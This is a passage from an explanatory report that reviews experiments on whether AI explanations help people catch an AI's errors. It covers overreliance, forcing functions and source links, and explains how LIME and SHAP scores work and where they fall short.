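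The researchers have since studied what they call "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in a newer version of the paper, rationales reduced productive overrides. Evaluators who saw rationales became especially likely to follow the AI's recommendations to reject, so they turned down more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The paper attributes this to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Wright's article does not say how many overrides were lost, so the size of the effect is unclear.

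The two versions also differ on whether AI advice with rationales led to better decisions than screening without AI. The 2025 paper found that it did, as did bare recommendations. The newer version, as Wright quotes it, reports better decisions only with the bare recommendations. In both versions, the rationales increased compliance but did not improve decision quality. An expert panel judged quality, and experts can be wrong about early ideas, so an override that went against the panel's judgment was not necessarily a mistake.

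In the mouse-movement data, when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to override it, particularly when they had a rationale to read. The rationale may have given careful evaluators something specific to check. But evaluators who already disagreed with the AI may also have clicked more to find grounds for overruling it, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

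*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) provides more direct evidence that explanations draw attention away from the case. It used eye tracking to study a prototype that advises on nurses' shifts. When the advice came with explanations, users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. They generally welcomed the explanations, and some said these made them more willing to act on the advice. But they accepted about as much of the advice as they did without explanations, and their confidence in their decisions did not change significantly. So less checking does not always mean more acceptance, at least in a prototype whose explanations the researchers judged not clear or concise enough.

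In Khanna and colleagues' study, explanations of wrong advice most misled the students who had started out right. When students had first favoured the correct medicine and the AI then recommended a wrong one, those without explanations still put 35.7% of their points on the correct medicine, while those with explanations put only 21.3% on it. Students who had started out wrong could lose few points to bad advice, and they gained a lot from explanations when the AI was right, ending with 88.4% on the correct medicine instead of 74.6%. Explanations can therefore help people correct their own mistakes while making it harder for them to catch the AI's. This matters for oversight, which depends on people who were right before they saw the AI's advice.

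The students also became more certain of their answers when wrong advice came with an explanation. In an office where staff can refer a doubtful case to a colleague, someone who feels sure has no reason to refer it.

Explanations account for only part of the overreliance, though. Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the way students changed their minds. Students who saw reasons for correct advice behaved as if the AI were right 88% of the time, 15 points above its true rate, a figure the paper's abstract highlights. But students who saw no reasons already behaved as if it were right 84% of the time, so the explanation added only about four points.

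### When more detail looks like confirmation

GSA's final clause calls for a summary of a system's intermediate actions, which is another form of transparency besides explanations and may affect readers in its own way. Mishra and colleagues tested something comparable by showing some participants only the AI's overall verdict on a car's price. Others also saw two more verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. If those two conflicted, participants would have a reason to look more closely.

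When the two verdicts conflicted, showing them to participants made almost no difference. Participants rejected 46.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 46.2% when they saw only the overall verdict. When the verdicts agreed, participants trusted the advice much more. They accepted 80.0% of the right advice instead of 70.8%, but rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice instead of 37.5%.

The researchers had arranged the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two verdicts agreed, which made agreement uninformative. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake, but participants seem to have treated them like the opinions of two independent appraisers.

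In a deployed system, agreement might well be a sign that the answer is right, and it would then be sensible to give it some weight. The experiment cannot show how people would respond to a signal that did predict errors. Its results on wrong advice also rest on only eight car listings with agreeing verdicts and eight with conflicting ones. Still, the result suggests caution about long activity logs. Suppose a benefits assistant reports that it read the payslip, calculated the income and compared it with the limit, and that every step supports refusal. If it misread the payslip, the later steps only repeat the error, but a caseworker may see three reasons to believe the result.

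Participants who received the most information, both the separate verdicts and written explanations, accepted 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% among those who saw only the overall verdict. They rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. Plotted against each other, these differences look almost exactly as they would if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

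### Can explanations expose a biased system?

Buyers also want explanations so that staff can notice discrimination. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment on this led by Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas at Austin. An AI system predicted from short online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override its predictions. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, some saw explanations that highlighted words related to gender, and others saw no explanation.

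People who saw the gendered words, a sign of possible bias, overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw the job-related words, but their overrides were no more accurate. Neither kind of explanation made decisions more accurate than showing none, and De-Arteaga says the decisions did not become fairer either.

The AI's prediction can be right even if it used a word that reveals someone's gender. Knowing that the AI used the word "she" doesn't tell a participant whether the woman is a professor. Job-related words caused the opposite problem. Participants who saw them often assumed that the system had no gender bias and overrode it less. But a model can pick up gender from words that look relevant to the job, just as a benefits model might pick up ethnicity from a postcode.

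This should worry a buyer, because the supplier usually decides which features an explanation displays. A list of respectable-looking factors can reassure staff about a biased system even if nobody intended to mislead them. The classification task was artificial and had low stakes, so the 4.5-point figure would not carry over to a benefits office, but the mechanism probably would. That is another reason to look for discrimination by comparing results across groups, as DWP did.

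### How general is the pattern?

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

The recent experiments fit this finding. Laypeople in the dermatology study were right 75.8% of the time with help from an AI that was right 83.3% of the time. The best-performing group of medical students put 72.1% of their points on the correct answer, slightly less than if they had always backed the AI. The car buyers with the fullest information were right 66.9% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. In all three experiments, people lost more by rejecting right advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice.

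That pooled result concerns AI assistance in general. Another meta-analysis, which Mishra and colleagues cite, looked at explanations specifically. It found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations helped no more than showing the prediction alone.

An average effect of zero on performance could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help when the AI's advice is right and hurt when it is wrong, by amounts that roughly cancel out. The second possibility would be much worse for oversight. Small studies may also miss modest gains. Mishra and colleagues calculated that even with 240 participants they could reliably detect only differences of 3.7 points or more in overall accuracy, and the gain from explanations in their study was 2.9 points. The pooled results are good evidence against large benefits, but much weaker evidence about error detection.

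Schemmer and colleagues report a more favourable result in an experiment that Mishra and colleagues also discuss. Explanations that showed the importance of each feature led people to adopt more of the AI's correct advice without making them worse at overriding its incorrect advice. A deployer could reasonably want such an explanation, since it reduces underreliance with no apparent downside. But people still did not catch more errors, which a clause promising better oversight would require.

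### Would trained operators do better?

The most obvious objection to this research is that its participants are not professionals. Someone paid a few pounds to judge used cars has little reason to look for the AI's mistakes and may not know enough to find them. An experienced caseworker, by contrast, has seen thousands of payslips and may be held responsible for a wrong decision.

Xu and colleagues provide the best support for this objection. Besides the laypeople, they tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin condition in a photograph without a list of options. They report that the physicians benefited from the AI's help with written explanations whether its prediction was right or wrong, while laypeople did worse when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, more cautiously says that the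 effect fades sharply with clinical training, "though not completely".

People who can resist a bad explanation may still not benefit from a good one. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) found that the AI's prediction alone improved the physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points, while the prediction with a written explanation improved it by 17.7. The difference was not statistically significant, so the explanations may have done no harm, but there is no sign that they helped. They did bring the physicians' confidence more closely into line with whether they were right, which could be useful where unsure staff can ask for a second opinion.

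The physicians' resistance may also be partly due to the difficulty of the task. Without AI, their first answer was correct in only 11.5% of cases, so they rarely had a correct diagnosis for a bad explanation to overturn. Among Khanna and colleagues' medical students, explanations of wrong advice did much more damage to those who had started out right (14.4 points) than to those who had started out wrong (1.3 points). If physicians respond the same way, they could seem resistant on very hard cases but still be misled on cases they would normally get right. Xu and colleagues caution that their two experiments are not directly comparable, because laypeople and physicians did different tasks.

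Other studies of professionals have had differing results. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) asked radiologists to judge how likely lung nodules were to be malignant. When the model was right, they did best with both scores for the nodule's attributes and images of typical examples. When it was wrong, explanations could lead them to accept its error. They had less information than they would in practice, which may have made them rely on the model more.

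*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* is more encouraging. It tested 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, who each diagnosed 20 real cases in their own words. Their diagnoses were more accurate when the AI's answer came with a step-by-step explanation than when it came alone. The task was realistic, but overall accuracy alone cannot show that the radiologists rejected more wrong answers.

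Of the 228 evaluators in the MIT Solve experiment, 72 counted as experts, and the rationales affected them much as they affected the others. But Lane and colleagues defined experts by their affiliation with MIT Solve, as staff, sponsors or reviewers. That is a weaker qualification than a doctor's training, and the subjective criteria gave even real experts few facts to check.

The objection is partly right. Experiments on laypeople probably exaggerate how much explanations harm the performance of well-trained staff, and a buyer should not assume that the 21-point drop in the dermatology study applies to its own caseworkers. But there is much less evidence that trained staff use explanations to find errors. Almost all of it comes from medicine, where operators have years of formal training, while many of the people who check AI outputs in public offices have far less training.

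### Do long experiments make people careless?

Another objection to the experiments' design is that participants often answer dozens of similar questions in one sitting and may get bored. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, by Zhang, Tong and colleagues, lists studies that found overreliance in series of 20 to 50 tasks. In one of these studies, by Bansal and colleagues, one task was to judge the sentiment of 50 texts.

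Zhang and colleagues tested the objection with 47 participants, who each matched 50 biographies to occupations with help from an AI. One group did all 50 in a single session, and the other did them in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. One of the AI's predictions in every block of five was wrong, so the researchers could track overreliance throughout the task.

People became less careful, spending less time on each biography and agreeing with the AI more often. In the single-session group, the share who accepted the wrong prediction rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. Splitting the work into short sessions did not solve the problem, and that group was slightly more overreliant on average. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the design may have replaced one source of irritation with another. The experiment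 had only 47 people across four conditions, which is too few to settle the matter.

Boredom is unlikely to explain the more recent results, because those experiments were short. Each person saw 12 photographs in the dermatology study, 15 cases in the medical student study and 16 listings in the car study. The car study also made people wait at least 20 seconds before leaving a listing.

The objection is stronger for some jobs than for others. The experiments may overstate how careless a doctor would be when consulting an AI about one puzzling patient, since that is unlike answering 50 survey questions. But a caseworker who has forty files to clear every day works in conditions much like the experiment's. For that kind of job, buyers need to measure complacency over a long series of cases, among other things.

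Mistakes may be even harder to catch in real work. In most of these experiments the AI was wrong in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, so participants had regular chances to notice a mistake. If a deployed system is wrong once in fifty cases, an operator could work for hours without seeing an error. But the car buyers never found out whether their answers were right, so they could not learn from experience as operators can. Whether caseworkers learn depends on how often they hear that a decision they approved was wrong.

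### If accuracy rises, does error detection matter?

Supporters of explanations can reply that people make more correct decisions with them overall, so it may seem unreasonable to object to how people reach those decisions. Some patients who would have got the wrong medicine get the right one.

This is a serious argument, but explanations can pass such a test even when the AI is too inaccurate for most organisations to buy. With effects the size of those in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations would raise overall accuracy for any AI that was right more than 44% of the time. In the dermatology study, the threshold for written explanations, compared with the prediction alone, would be about 58%.

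The argument also assumes that all mistakes matter equally. For every 1,000 decisions at the AI's actual accuracy in the medical experiment, explanations led to about 46 more correct answers in cases where the AI was right and about 13 fewer in cases where it was wrong. (This treats the students' points as if they were decisions.) A hospital would be better off without the explanations if it considered accepting a wrong answer from the AI more than three and a half times as bad as rejecting a right one. The ratio for laypeople in the dermatology study is about 3.7.

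Whether an office crosses that line depends on its work. A benefits office easily could, if wrongly overruling the tool delays an applicant by a few days and wrongly following it means a family loses its food assistance. For an organisation that sorts incoming mail, the two kinds of mistake may be about equally harmful. It could sensibly choose the explanations for their overall gain, but it shouldn't describe them as a safeguard against the AI's errors.

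## When do explanations help, and when do they mislead?

People seem to read an AI's explanation only when it saves them more work than it takes to read. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain overreliance. Someone who receives advice from an AI can accept it with no effort, do the task alone, or check the advice, and she weighs the effort of each option against what she would gain from a right answer. An explanation changes her choice only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch. If reading it takes about as long as the task, she will often skip it and accept the advice.

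The researchers tested this account on 731 people who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, its route always ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

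| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50), with or without a highlighted route | The route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 340 | Highlighted route, or the same route in words ("left, up, right...") | Less overreliance with the highlighted route in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 | How plainly the route revealed a mistake | No overreliance when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
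| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Pay that people would give up to get the route | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for highlights than for words |

(Studies 2 and 3 reused data from earlier participants, so the column adds up to more than 731.)

The results mostly fit the account. A highlighted route saves little work in a small maze but a lot in a large one. Written directions are so tedious to follow that they did no better than the AI's answer alone. The complete absence of overreliance in the third study is limited evidence, because only 15 people saw the blue route and the study was exploratory. The researchers also expected the highlighted route to help in medium mazes, but it did not.

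People accepted more wrong answers when the bonus for a right one was small. This matters for deployers because no supplier can provide the incentive to answer correctly. The result also fits Gaube and colleagues' warning about productivity targets.

### A maze and a credit score

The explanations in the maze experiments were ideal because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw in the argument. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is why they worked. In their view, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and describing how the AI reached it is not enough.

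A person may have to try many routes to find a way through a maze, but she can check a route someone else has drawn by following it, which takes time in proportion to its length. Explanations that make an AI's answer this easy to check could make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time, helping a person who is right 80% of the time on her own. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and solves the rest herself, so her accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

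Even in a maze, checking the AI's route has limits. If the route crosses a wall, the person knows the AI's argument has failed, but she still has to find the right exit. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them would not be enough, because she would also need to see the routes to the other two.

Suppose a bank's model rates a loan applicant as high risk and lists the weight of each factor. Two missed payments raised the risk score most, a recent change of address raised it a little, and a steady income lowered it. The loan officer can catch an error in the data by checking the file to see whether the applicant really missed two payments. But she can't tell from the weights whether the applicant will repay. She has no correct set of weights to compare them with, and of two applicants with identical files, one may repay and the other default.

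A list of weights can occasionally show that a model decided for an absurd reason, as when it diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because an AI often makes a bad decision for a believable reason. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices that reason may then reject good advice.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 24 of these, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. People and AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone in only three of the 24, and in those three they also did so without explanations. In the other five comparisons, the explanation did allow verification, and the team outperformed both every time. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification,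 and one of the five successes is the maze research, so the table is more useful as a summary of their theory than as an independent test of it.

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed data on actual loan decisions and hiring decisions from 242 people who had seen either feature scores or a general description of the model's rules. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, the effect of the scores depended on the reader. Among people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking less, 11% copied the AI's mistake with feature scores and 28% with general rules. Among those who enjoyed it more, about 24% copied it with scores and 17% with rules. Perhaps the more analytical readers found it easier to build a justification from the scores. The result rests on only 133 decisions, and every participant saw an explanation, so the study cannot show whether either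 kind was better than none.

### Hard to work out, or hard to judge?

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations reduced overreliance only on easy decisions, which seems at first to contradict the maze studies. The researchers asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each subject's profession from a list of five, with advice from an AI. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the AI.

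The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI to help them. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the five answers are equally popular. A biography on which 84% agree scores 0.2, and one on which half agree scores about 0.63.

On the easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong predictions than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted slightly more of them. The evidence is moderate. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for whether people found the correct profession (p = 0.118). The researchers had predicted that explanations would make no difference on easy decisions,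 so that benefit needs to be replicated.

The two sets of results are consistent once we distinguish two kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one answer that anyone can confirm. A biography takes a minute to read, but it is difficult when it could describe either a teacher or a professor, and highlighted words don't settle which. Highlights help on an easy biography because the reader already knows the answer and can see when the AI relied on the wrong words.

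An AI's explanation is easier to check for some benefits tasks than for others. Adding up a year of irregular wages is laborious but has a correct total, so a tool that shows its sum and links to each payslip could save a caseworker an hour and still let her spot a missing month. Whether someone had a good reason to leave a job is a matter of judgment, so a list of the factors behind the AI's answer gives her little to test it against. This is also the kind of case where an office most wants a human.

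A caseworker who can't verify the AI's answer might reasonably defer to it. Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance for this reason. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI almost always, following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would ask whether the caseworker relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the AI. That is a fairer way to judge an individual caseworker, but an office still needs to count the errors that get through, because if every caseworker sensibly defers on every hard case, nobody catches the AI's mistakes on those cases.

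Explanations that help with easy decisions still have some value. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them where people supervise large numbers of simple decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. Most of the files in a caseworker's queue may be just as simple, and a family can still lose its food assistance because of an obvious mistake.

### How explanations mislead

Explanations can also make an AI seem more competent than it is. Fok and Weld cite studies in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of how good the explanation was. One participant interviewed for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) said they judged a response by "how well ChatGPT explains the answer". That is a reasonable way to judge a colleague, who usually has to understand a subject to explain it well, but a language model can explain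 a wrong answer just as fluently. But the written directions in the maze studies did not increase overreliance, perhaps because few people bothered to follow them.

A second possible danger is that people start to see the decision as the AI's responsibility. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made their own judgment, saw the AI's, and could then change their answer. The researchers set the AI to be right only half the time. About half the participants also saw feature scores. Across the 12 cars, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one an average of once, and corrected their own mistakes an average of only 0.6 times.

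Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. In the researchers' statistical model, perceived transparency was directly linked to fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible, and both were linked to more harmful switches (0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 for trust in competence and 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 for responsibility). The three figures add up to 0.173, so greater perceived transparency went with more harmful switches overall.

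This is much weaker evidence than an experiment on responsibility would provide, because the researchers randomised only the explanations. Seeing an explanation had a correlation of 0.105 with harmful switches, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. Its correlations with trust and responsibility were no larger. People also gave their ratings after the task, so those who had followed the AI may have assigned it responsibility in hindsight. The mechanism is still plausible, since a caseworker who thinks of a refusal as the system's decision has less reason to check it.

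Explanations can also teach people things that aren't true. In *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), 160 people identified the architectural style of buildings from photographs. One group worked without AI. The other three groups received advice that was always correct, either alone, with a correct explanation, or with an explanation that described the wrong style. Everyone then classified six more buildings without help.

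In that final test, people who had seen correct explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 63.3% of those who had seen incorrect ones. The researchers call this a misinformation effect, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.085). People who had seen incorrect explanations did about as well as those who had seen only the advice (65.4%), and better than those who had never had an AI (51.3%). The clearest sign of harm was that people who had seen incorrect explanations scored lower when describing the three styles in their own words (54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the advice). The test took place in the same session, so it did not measure how long a wrong lesson lasts.

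People can draw false conclusions even from a correct explanation. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) found that counterfactual explanations could change what lay users believed about cause and effect, although the AI had only learned correlations. Suppose a fraud detection tool reports that it would not have flagged a household if the postcode had been different. A caseworker could conclude that living in certain areas causes fraud, and apply that belief to files the tool has not processed.

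*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of how the AI's choice differed from the one a person would probably make. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. A more skilled caseworker should be better able to notice the tool's mistakes later, though that would need to be tested separately.

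### Does expertise protect people?

Experts have more knowledge to check an explanation against. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Yin in which feature scores helped participants rely on the AI more appropriately in a task they knew a lot about, but not in one they knew less about. In the dermatology research, physicians also resisted wrong explanations better than laypeople did.

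*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams. On some questions, each team first agreed on its own answer and then saw answers from two AIs, with explanations and confidence scores. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of cases and missed a correct suggestion in only 3.9%. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer, as one would expect if people use explanations to check the AIs' answers.

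But when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team missed the correct suggestion 64.5% of the time, and the most skilled teams were especially likely to miss it. Experts may be good at rejecting advice that contradicts what they know but poor at noticing when an AI shares their mistake. The low overall rates also can't be attributed to expertise alone, because the players were highly motivated, worked in teams and always answered before seeing the advice.

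Expertise is also the remedy that takes longest to acquire. These players had competed for three years on average, and a benefits office with high staff turnover may have few caseworkers with that much experience.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An office can require staff to record their own decision before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts quick judgments to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

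Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of holding back an AI's suggestion in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.

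When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people under the forcing measures followed it 48% of the time, while people who saw the advice immediately followed it 64% of the time. The forcing measures also raised the share of correct ingredient choices from 8% to 27%. People without any AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so the measures recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three measures did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting.

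Across all questions, however, people chose the right ingredient about equally often with and without forcing (57% and 56%). Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, and the published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% in those cases. In 1,000 choices overall, forcing would produce nearly 50 more right answers where the AI was wrong and nearly 40 fewer where it was right. An office that cares much more about the cases where the AI is wrong would still choose forcing.

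The office would also have to allow for the extra time. A 30-second wait on each of forty files adds 20 minutes to a caseworker's day. Deciding before seeing the tool's output takes far longer, because she has to work through every file as if the tool did not exist, which removes much of the reason for buying it. The office could limit the requirement to decisions where an error would do serious harm, such as ending a family's benefits. Staff may still dislike it, since participants rated the systems with forcing measures as more complex.

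Bad explanations can still mislead people who decide first. In Khanna and colleagues' study, medical students answered first, and explanations of wrong advice still misled them. Participants in the car-price study also decided first. A clear benefit of deciding first is that the office has a record of what its staff thought beforehand, so it can see how often the AI's advice led them to abandon a correct decision.

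### Source links and visible inconsistencies

Source links are the most direct way to make answers from systems built on language models verifiable. Fok and Weld point out that a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm. Highlighted words in a film review, however, don't prove that the reviewer liked the film.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* begins with a study of 16 people answering questions with ChatGPT. Participants gave the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. In one case, ChatGPT used the wrong board size for a question about grains of rice on a Go board. The participant accepted its answer at first, then found the mistake in the sources.

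The researchers then ran a larger experiment in which half the AI's answers were wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review its results along with other research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and noticeable inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. Blanchard et al. suggest that sources make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make an answer feel complete.

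Links help only people who open them, and opening them takes time on every file. In the 16-person study, sources generally made people more confident, so a link may reassure a caseworker who never clicks on it. On four of the 30 occasions when people did check, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer. One participant lost confidence when some links failed to open or led to irrelevant pages, so bad links could also lead staff to reject a correct answer.

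Inconsistencies help people notice that something may be wrong. When ChatGPT gave two different years for Tesla's first car, one participant spent time on three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. But inconsistencies may also lead people to reject good advice. In the architecture experiment, the AI was always right, but some of its explanations didn't match its answers. People with mismatched explanations chose the correct style 86.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for those with matching ones.

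A buyer could ask the supplier not to hide the tool's contradictions. For instance, the tool could process each case twice and alert the caseworker when the answers differ. It should probably stay silent when they agree, since matching verdicts made the used-car buyers less critical.

A general warning is the easiest remedy, but it seems to do little. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its advice on diagnoses. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better, improving error detection across three kinds of task. A supplier could put that information in its general documentation, and the deployer could show it beside the relevant cases. However, caseworkers may then also overturn some of the tool's correct decisions about those cases.

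## Do after-the-fact explanations describe what the model did?

Post-hoc explanations describe how a model's output changes when someone alters its inputs, which is less than many buyers assume. Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, a dissertation on European data protection law, writes that explainability presents "the cognitive steps taken by the machine". LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods, do not recover these steps. Both run the model on altered versions of a case, without examining the model's internal workings, and use the results to give each input a score. These scores can be accurate and useful, but they depend on choices that readers rarely see. A caseworker could check every reason on her screen and still learn little about what produced the output.

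### How LIME and SHAP produce their scores

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to sort claimants' letters into urgent and routine, and the model marks one letter as urgent. LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains the result in five steps:

1. It breaks the letter into parts a person can recognise, such as words.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of words removed.
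3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It weights the copies, so that those closest to the original letter count most.
5. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few words, that reproduces the recorded outputs as closely as possible.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, if *f* is the original model, *g* the simple one and π(*z*) the closeness of copy *z* to the original letter, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

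Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

with a limit on how many words *g* may use. If "eviction" gets a large weight, then removing that word from letters much like this one tends to make the model treat them as less urgent.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this method can fail. If the model behaves erratically even on close copies of an input, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well. The parts used in the explanation can also be unsuitable. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which no selection of patches would reveal. The researchers suggest estimating how well the simple model fits and showing users the result, so that a caseworker would at least know when an explanation is poor.

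Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the inputs are the players. The method starts from a comparison case, called the baseline, replaces its values with the applicant's, one at a time, and records how much the output changes each time. An input's effect can depend on which others have already been replaced, so SHAP averages that effect over every possible order.

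The score for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The second bracket is the change in output from adding input *i* to the group. The first is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly that group comes before *i*. The scores add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's. With 20 inputs, each score requires about half a million groups, so the software usually estimates it from a sample.

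### One decision, several reasons

A two-input model shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a tool flags a household only if its wages have recently risen (*x* = 1) and a second adult lives there (*y* = 1), so that *f* = *x*·*y*. It flags a household at (1,1).

| Baseline | Order of replacement | Score for wages (*x*) | Score for second adult (*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | *x*, then *y* | 0 | 1 |
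| (0,0) | *y*, then *x* | 1 | 0 |
| (0,0) | **Average** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| (0,1) | *x*, then *y* | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | *y*, then *x* | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | **Average** | **1** | **0** |

The stated reason changes from "wages and second adult equally" to "wages alone", although the model and the household stay the same. Both calculations are correct. With the second baseline, SHAP compares the household to another two-adult household that differs only in that its wages haven't risen, so the second adult gets a score of zero. A caseworker who sees that score could easily conclude that household size played no part, but the tool would not have flagged a single adult with the same wage rise.

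SHAP also requires someone to decide what it means for an input to be absent. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores meets three reasonable conditions, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that the proof applies only after that decision is made. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in the missing values: drawing them at random, drawing values that fit the inputs already present, or following the causal links between inputs. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes that users also commonly average over many baselines. This avoids dependence on one odd comparison, but someone still has to choose the population from which the baselines are drawn.

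Drawing values that fit the other inputs can give a high score to an input the model ignores, even though this approach sounds the most realistic. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs, and the approach also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model relied on a person's age.

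Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan by comparing the applicant with a baseline that shares her fixed characteristics, so that the scores cover only things she can change. But if the baseline has her age, age gets a score of zero no matter how heavily the model relies on it. The explanation would be more practical for her, but it would hide age discrimination from an auditor.

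Explanation methods can also disagree with each other about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 had seen this happen. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the decision in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

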